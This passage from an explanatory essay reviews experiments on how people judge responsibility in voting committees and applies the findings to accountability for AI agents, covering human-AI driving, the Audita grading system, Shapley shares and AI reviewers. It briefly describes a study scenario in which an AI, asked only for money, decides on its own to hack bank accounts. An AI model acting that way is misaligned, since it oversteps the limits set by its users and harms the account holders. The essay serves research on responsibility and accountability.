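The estimates match the prediction. For corporal punishment, the effect of pivotality on responsibility could be zero, but the number of causes had a reliable effect. Langenhoff and colleagues suggest that people judging a bad policy care more about the voter's character. Experiment 3 did not measure surprise, so it could not test that explanation directly.

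In an earlier draft with only these three experiments, Langenhoff and colleagues concluded that dispositional inference becomes the more relevant part of their model in moral cases. They then preregistered their predictions and ran Experiment 4, in which 50 people judged 24 policies. The policies ranged from larger public rubbish bins to lying to citizens about an oil leak that was poisoning their drinking water. Each policy needed two votes to pass and received two, three, four or five. Participants first rated how bad the policy was. They then rated how important, surprising and wrongful one of the yes votes was, and how responsible the voter was.

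Averaging the published results for the individual policies shows how ratings fell as the majority grew:

| Yes votes | Pivotality | Importance | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88 | 87 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 53 | 61 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 48 | 55 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 37 | 49 |

The first additional vote had by far the largest effect, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that a voter in the unanimous committee is a quarter as responsible as one whose vote was needed, but the responsibility ratings fell by less than half. Because the threshold was always two, each extra yes vote changed both pivotality and the number of causes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

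Average importance correlated .99 with average responsibility, but the same people gave both ratings on the same screen, and they may have seen little difference between asking how important Tim's vote was for the policy passing and how responsible Tim was for it passing. Surprise again had a small effect, with 20 more points of surprise adding only one point of responsibility. Importance alone best predicted the responsibility ratings of 31 participants, while importance and surprise together best predicted those of 11.

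Judgments of wrongfulness followed a different pattern, correlating .78 with surprise but −.03 with importance, and surprise alone was the best model for 32 participants. Surprise may simply reflect how bad the policy was, though, since votes for bad policies were more surprising and a policy's badness correlated .96 with the wrongfulness of voting for it. In both experiments, participants held a voter less responsible for a bad policy's passing when many others had also voted for it, but they did not judge the vote less wrong. A measure such as 1/(k+1) might therefore describe judgments of responsibility reasonably well without describing judgments of wrongfulness.

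Langenhoff and colleagues preregistered the prediction that importance would matter more for responsibility when a policy was morally neutral, and that surprise would matter more when it was morally bad. The effect of importance did not differ reliably between the two kinds of policy. They report that surprise did not matter more for bad policies either, but their table of estimates conflicts with this. In the table, neutral policies are coded as −0.5 and bad ones as 0.5, and the interaction with surprise is 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.13. With that coding, surprise did matter more for bad policies, as predicted. But in the text they describe the predicted interaction as negative, which would fit the opposite coding, so the mistake may be in the coding note. The effect is small either way, since the estimated weight of surprise is 0.09 for one kind of policy and 0.01 for the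 other.

Langenhoff and colleagues point to the wording of the questions to explain why the experiments gave different results about moral context. The question in Experiment 3 was about responsibility for corporal punishment being introduced, which people may have understood as a moral question. In Experiment 4, it was about responsibility for the policy passing, which sounds more like a question about cause.

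The ratings of individual policies suggest that pivotality may have mattered less for bad policies in this experiment too. When a vote was pivotal, the policy's badness made hardly any difference. Responsibility averaged 88 for the font change and 87 for corporal punishment. When all five members voted yes, it averaged 40 for larger bins and 56 for making it illegal for disabled people to get a job. Average importance was also higher for the ban, at 45 compared with 28. The preregistered test could have missed this pattern because it used importance ratings that already reflected how bad the policy was. Each policy appeared with only one number of yes votes, so it would take another experiment to find out.

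### Expectations and intentions

Participants saw each voter act only once, so the experiments cannot show whether people compare an action with what they expect of that particular person or of a reasonable person. The model assigns less responsibility for a bad act to someone with a known history of bad behaviour than to someone whose bad act came as a surprise, even though both fall equally short of what people expect of a reasonable person. Langenhoff and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It would be serious for anyone using the model as a rule for accountability, because a record of misconduct would reduce responsibility for the next offence.

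The model also treats surprise and importance as independent, although their average ratings correlated at .35 in Experiment 4. It assumes that observers know exactly how everyone voted. Every member in the experiments had one vote of equal weight, so the results don't show how people would judge Halpern's example in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three.

The model accounts for what a voter knew or intended only through the observer's expectations. Someone who votes for a policy knowing that it will do harm reveals more about their character than someone who is unaware of the harm, but the model has no separate variable for this knowledge. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg later added inferred intentions in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, using animated scenes in which one player helps or hinders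 another. In two experiments, responsibility ratings correlated .94 and .95 with a combination of judgments about the player's intention and about what would have happened without the player, compared with .81 to .87 for either kind of judgment alone.

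## What the findings mean for holding AI agents accountable

Langenhoff and colleagues discuss AI in only one short passage of their 2021 paper. They write that precise predictions about how people assign responsibility matter for designing AI agents that behave responsibly. Their example is a self-driving car that must either risk hitting a child on a bicycle or swerve towards oncoming traffic. This example concerns what the car should do, and they don't propose a way to decide who should be held accountable for a crash.

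Other researchers have used the experiments to choose a measure of responsibility for AI. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences can teach about making AI systems explain themselves, favors Chockler and Halpern's measure, partly because it matched people's judgments better than two other models in the triangle-counting game and partly because a formal definition is easier to use in software. Agreement with human judgment is a good reason to use the measure for explanations, which have to make sense to the people who receive them, but using it to hold an agent accountable needs a separate argument.

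### A human and an AI sharing a car

Gerstenberg later studied how people judge a human and an AI that work together. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) showed 16 animated car journeys on a small grid of streets to 50 people. Either the human or the AI started driving. At some point the AI asked whether to switch drivers, and the human decided. The human knew which roads were closed, while the AI knew where traffic was heavy. The car always arrived late, and participants rated how responsible the human and the AI each were for this, from 0 to 100.

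The journeys in each pair differed only in the traffic on a road the car never took. In one of the two, the car would have arrived on time if the human had made the other choice. Participants held the human about 6.5 points more responsible in that case, but the 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 13.8, so the effect could be zero. They also held the human more responsible for a choice that was poor given what the human knew. The AI's average rating stayed the same.

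The model that best predicted the average ratings of the human combined how likely the other choice had been with whether it would have succeeded. Its predictions correlated .83 with the ratings, compared with .38 for a model based only on how long the human drove. For the AI, driving time alone correlated .96 with the ratings, compared with .64 for a model based on what would have happened without the AI.

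Only the human could decide who drove, so the human and the AI differed in role as well as in nature, and participants' ratings of the AI varied little from one journey to the next. These results are not enough to conclude that people imagine alternatives for humans but not for machines. Driving time best predicted how 21 of the 50 participants rated the human, while the full model was best for only three. The experiment did not test the formula 1/(k+1).

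### Grading AI agents by the formula

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system of the same name that does use the formula. The system grades AI agents, robots and human supervisors after something goes wrong. Each signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system builds a structural model from this record, with one variable for every message sent and one for every message that someone should have sent but didn't, such as an order to halt.

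Audita first drops any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for causes under Halpern's 2015 definition and scores each one with that definition's version of 1/(k+1). Finally, it reruns the incident without the cause to check that the harm becomes less likely. An agent that belongs to several causes gets the highest of their scores.

The operator registers each agent's duties, and Audita classifies even a high-scoring agent as culpable only if it breached a duty and was a cause of the harm. If an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome, Audita reports the breach but assigns the agent no responsibility for the harm. An agent that followed its rules while passing on a harmful command counts as involved but not culpable. Du and Chen offer these verdicts as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, not as a division of legal liability.

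Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. Three models solved each problem, another combined their answers, and two more planned and checked the work. When the team failed, Audita's scores differed from the correct ones by 0.159 on average, compared with 0.589 for a language model that identified a culprit from the record. But Du and Chen calculated the correct scores from Chockler and Halpern's measure and the registered duties, so the test shows that Audita can recover the scores implied by its own theory. It is not evidence that people would agree with those scores or that they are fair.

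Audita's error rose to 0.408 without the duties. In another test, Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, which reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore decides much of the verdict, and the formula does not specify what those duties should be.

Asking a language model to judge instead also has problems. In simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the language models named a culprit every time, although the instructions allowed them to answer that there was none. Language models also may not judge as people do. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, found that language models mostly judged members of a team by how much force each exerted, while people also considered how hard each had tried and could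 have tried. *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), a related paper by the same researchers, reports that this difference appeared only when the team failed.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

Audita's scores need not add up to 1, because each is a degree of responsibility, not a share of a total. Mu and Najib (2026) instead divide a fixed total in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each member adds to a group over every order in which the members could join.

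In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one of them stops. If car 1 brakes, it has a 0.8 chance of stopping, while car 2 has only a 0.4 chance. The chance of a crash depends on which cars brake:

| | Car 2 brakes | Car 2 does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 brakes | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Car 1 does not brake | 0.6 | 1 |

Suppose neither car brakes. Car 1's failure to brake adds 0.48 to the chance of a crash if car 2 brakes (0.6 − 0.12) and 0.8 if car 2 does not (1 − 0.2). Car 1's responsibility is the average of the two, 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 a responsibility of 0.24, the average of 0.08 and 0.4. Car 1 gets more because it was better able to stop. The two shares add up to 0.88, which is how much the cars' choices raised the chance of a crash above the 0.12 that would remain if both braked.

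Chockler and Halpern's measure puts the cars in the same order but does not divide a fixed total between them. Given that car 2 did not brake, car 1 was pivotal if braking would have stopped it, and the probability of that was 0.8. Car 1's expected degree of responsibility is therefore 0.8. Car 2's is 0.4 by the same reasoning, so the two add up to 1.2.

Mu and Najib defend their method by proving that it has desirable properties, such as giving equal shares to agents who contribute equally. Du and Chen appeal to formal work on causation and to a test lawyers use for causation in negligence cases. Neither defence depends on how people judge, so the voting experiments can't confirm or refute either one.

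### Five reviewers approve a harmful action

Suppose a company has five AI reviewers and lets an action go ahead if at least three approve it. All five approve an action that does serious harm. Any one reviewer would have been pivotal only if two others had rejected it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The Shapley value gives each 1/5, because all five contributed equally.

The voting studies suggest how human observers might judge the reviewers, but this is an extrapolation because those studies were about people. The table compares the two formulas with two sets of human ratings out of 100. The 2015 regression predicts the first set for a committee of five with a threshold of three, assuming everyone who voted yes was following their party. The second set gives the average ratings in Experiment 4 by Langenhoff and colleagues for voters with the same degree of responsibility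 as the reviewers. The threshold in that experiment was two.

| Approvals | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | 2015 regression | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 67 | 87 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 54 | 61 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 46 | 55 |

When five committee members approve a policy instead of three, Halpern's degree of responsibility falls by two thirds, but the human ratings fall by only about a third. The Shapley value falls by 40%, which is closer to the ratings, although people may not use the rating scale to express ratios. But people held members of a unanimous committee more responsible when the policy needed every vote, and the Shapley value doesn't reflect this because it is 1/5 for five approvals whatever the threshold.

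A newer experiment suggests that the ratings might hardly fall. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026) asked 50 people about clubs in which five members voted on a proposal that needed three votes. Each extra yes vote lowered the ratings by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 10. But participants rated every member who had voted yes, and they saw diagrams of who could see whose vote, which may have drawn their attention away from the size of the majority. A reasonable guess is that, compared with a case where only three had approved, people would hold each of the five reviewers somewhat less responsible, but much more than a third as responsible.

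Influence between reviewers would probably matter too. In the same experiment, members who knew that others could see their vote were rated 8.34 on average, compared with 7.57 for members who voted independently. The formula can allow for influence if the structural model includes it. If two AI reviewers copy the first reviewer's verdict, a rejection by the first would leave only two approvals, so the first reviewer is pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1. But people did not seem to reason this way, because Hu and colleagues found that members whose votes were visible got about the same rating whether or not the people who saw them voted the same way.

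The choice of variables also matters if all five reviewers run on the same faulty model. An investigator who looks only at the five votes would miss the choice of model as a cause. An investigator who includes it as a variable will find that changing it alone would have prevented the harm, so whoever chose the model has a degree of responsibility of 1.

### Who chose to break the law

In a committee everyone does the same kind of thing, but a person using an AI agent usually gives an instruction that the agent carries out. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied such cases with a story in which someone wants money and gets it by having bank accounts hacked. In some versions the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In others the user asked only for money, and the AI decided to hack. A further experiment swapped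 the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. About 160 people took part in each experiment, and each read one version. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses:

| Who gave the instruction | Who decided to hack | Who hacked | Human's rating as a cause | AI's rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | AI | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Human | AI | AI | 50.9 | 79.5 |
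| AI | AI | Human | 84.4 | 56.3 |
| AI | Human | Human | 92.7 | 27.4 |

When the user asked only for money, participants considered the AI more of a cause. When the user specified both the goal and the means, they considered the user more of a cause, even though the AI did the hacking. If the losses required both the instruction and the hacking, Chockler and Halpern's measure can't explain that difference, because it gives each party a degree of responsibility of 1.

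Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average ratings were 24 without the user and 22 without the AI, which did not differ significantly. Participants therefore thought the losses depended about equally on both, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. Dependence could explain more of the result when the AI chose the means, because participants then thought the losses would have been much less likely without the AI (19) than without the user (41).

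Participants also rated the human higher than the AI, whether the human ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out or the reverse. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an instruction. That fits these results, but greater freedom did not always raise the AI's rating. An AI that chose both its goal and the means was rated 78.1, about the same as one that chose only the means.

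Two further experiments changed the other parties in the story. In one, adding a developer who had neglected safety lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. The other described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this lowered the user's rating as a cause from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. The two figures come from different groups of participants, but the drop is large.

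### From human judgments to accountability rules

Someone who wants to base accountability rules on these experiments needs an argument with three premises:

1. People's judgments of responsibility follow a known pattern.
2. The pattern is the same when some of the agents are AI systems.
3. Rules for holding agents accountable should match the way people judge.

The voting studies partly support the first premise. People hold voters more responsible when they are closer to being pivotal, but no single formula captures their ratings. The evidence for the second premise is weaker, because people in the hacking studies judged the same act differently depending on whether a human or an AI did it. Experiments can't establish the third premise, because it concerns what the rules should be. Carro and Lagnado call their work descriptive, not normative, but they expect it to inform liability law because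 courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm.

One objection to matching rules to judgments is that people may be biased. Langenhoff and colleagues cite the psychologist Mark Alicke, who argued that strong negative feelings create a desire to blame, so observers see a person of doubtful character as more of a cause than a virtuous person who did the same thing. The hacking stories suggest that if courts copied the ratings, a lawyer could reduce a user's responsibility by describing the AI as two components. A defender could reply that rules should follow only careful and informed judgments. But that would require a standard for telling which judgments are careful, and much of the justification for the rule would then come from that standard.

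Accountability rules also have purposes that a responsibility rating does not serve, such as preventing harm. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider AI systems that can refer difficult cases to a human. If the AI makes a mistake without asking for help, they hold both the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible. They do so even when the human would have made the same mistake, because they want AI systems always to consider whether a human could help.

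The formula 1/(k+1) could even work against prevention. A company with five reviewers could add four more that approve everything. If all nine approved a harmful action that needed three approvals, each reviewer's degree of responsibility would be 1/7, instead of 1/3 with the original five, though the action would be no safer.

Another purpose is to compensate victims, which requires shares that add up to the loss. If the five reviewers' action did $300,000 of damage and each had a degree of responsibility of 1/3, charging a third of the damage for each reviewer would raise $500,000. Equal shares would be $60,000 each. The AI reviewers have no money, so the law would still have to specify which company or person pays for them.

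The best reply to these objections is that people may not accept a verdict they can't understand. Gerstenberg makes a related point in a 2024 Stanford HAI interview about his research, *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* When an AI says that A caused B, people take it to mean that B would not have happened without A. If the AI uses the word differently, its explanations won't make sense to them. The same could happen with degrees of responsibility. Someone who reads that each of five reviewers is one third responsible may well think that the investigator made a mistake, because the shares add up to more than one.

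This is a good reason to explain verdicts in terms people understand, but it does not require the rules to reproduce average ratings. People can accept a rule they would not have thought of themselves if someone explains the reasons for it. But they can also be convinced too easily. In the interview, Gerstenberg warns that a jury might trust one AI-generated simulation of what would have happened if a driver had not been speeding, although the lawyers could have produced a hundred with different endings. He suggests that each side's expert should present many simulations and say how uncertain they are. *When AI meets counterfactuals* (Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues, 2025) discusses the further risk that such simulations could perpetuate stereotypes.

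### Reporting causation and breach separately

The experiments better support a more modest proposal of reporting what an agent caused separately from whether it did anything wrong. Langenhoff and colleagues found that judgments of responsibility depended mainly on how important a vote was, and judgments of wrongfulness on how surprising it was. A single score can't convey both judgments if they depend on different things.

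People seem to make a similar distinction for AI. When a user ordered an AI to hack bank accounts, participants in Carro and Lagnado's study rated the AI 62 as a cause but only 47 for blame. They rated the user 82 as a cause and 87 for blame.

Separate findings would also clarify the case of the five reviewers. Suppose two received false data and followed their rules correctly, while the other three ignored a warning. All five have a degree of responsibility of 1/3, but only those three breached a duty. Adding more careless reviewers would lower everyone's degree of responsibility without excusing anyone's breach. Similarly, participants judged a vote for a bad policy no less wrong when many others had voted the same way.

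But a wrongful act differs from a breach of duty. Participants judged how wrong it was to vote for a harmful policy, not whether the voter had broken a rule, and an operator could register duties that permit harmful acts or forbid harmless ones. The experiments also don't support requiring both breach and causation before penalising an agent, as a rule based on Audita's finding of culpability would. An operator who wants to prevent accidents might reasonably retrain or replace a reviewer that ignored a warning, even if the other reviewers rejected the action and no harm followed.
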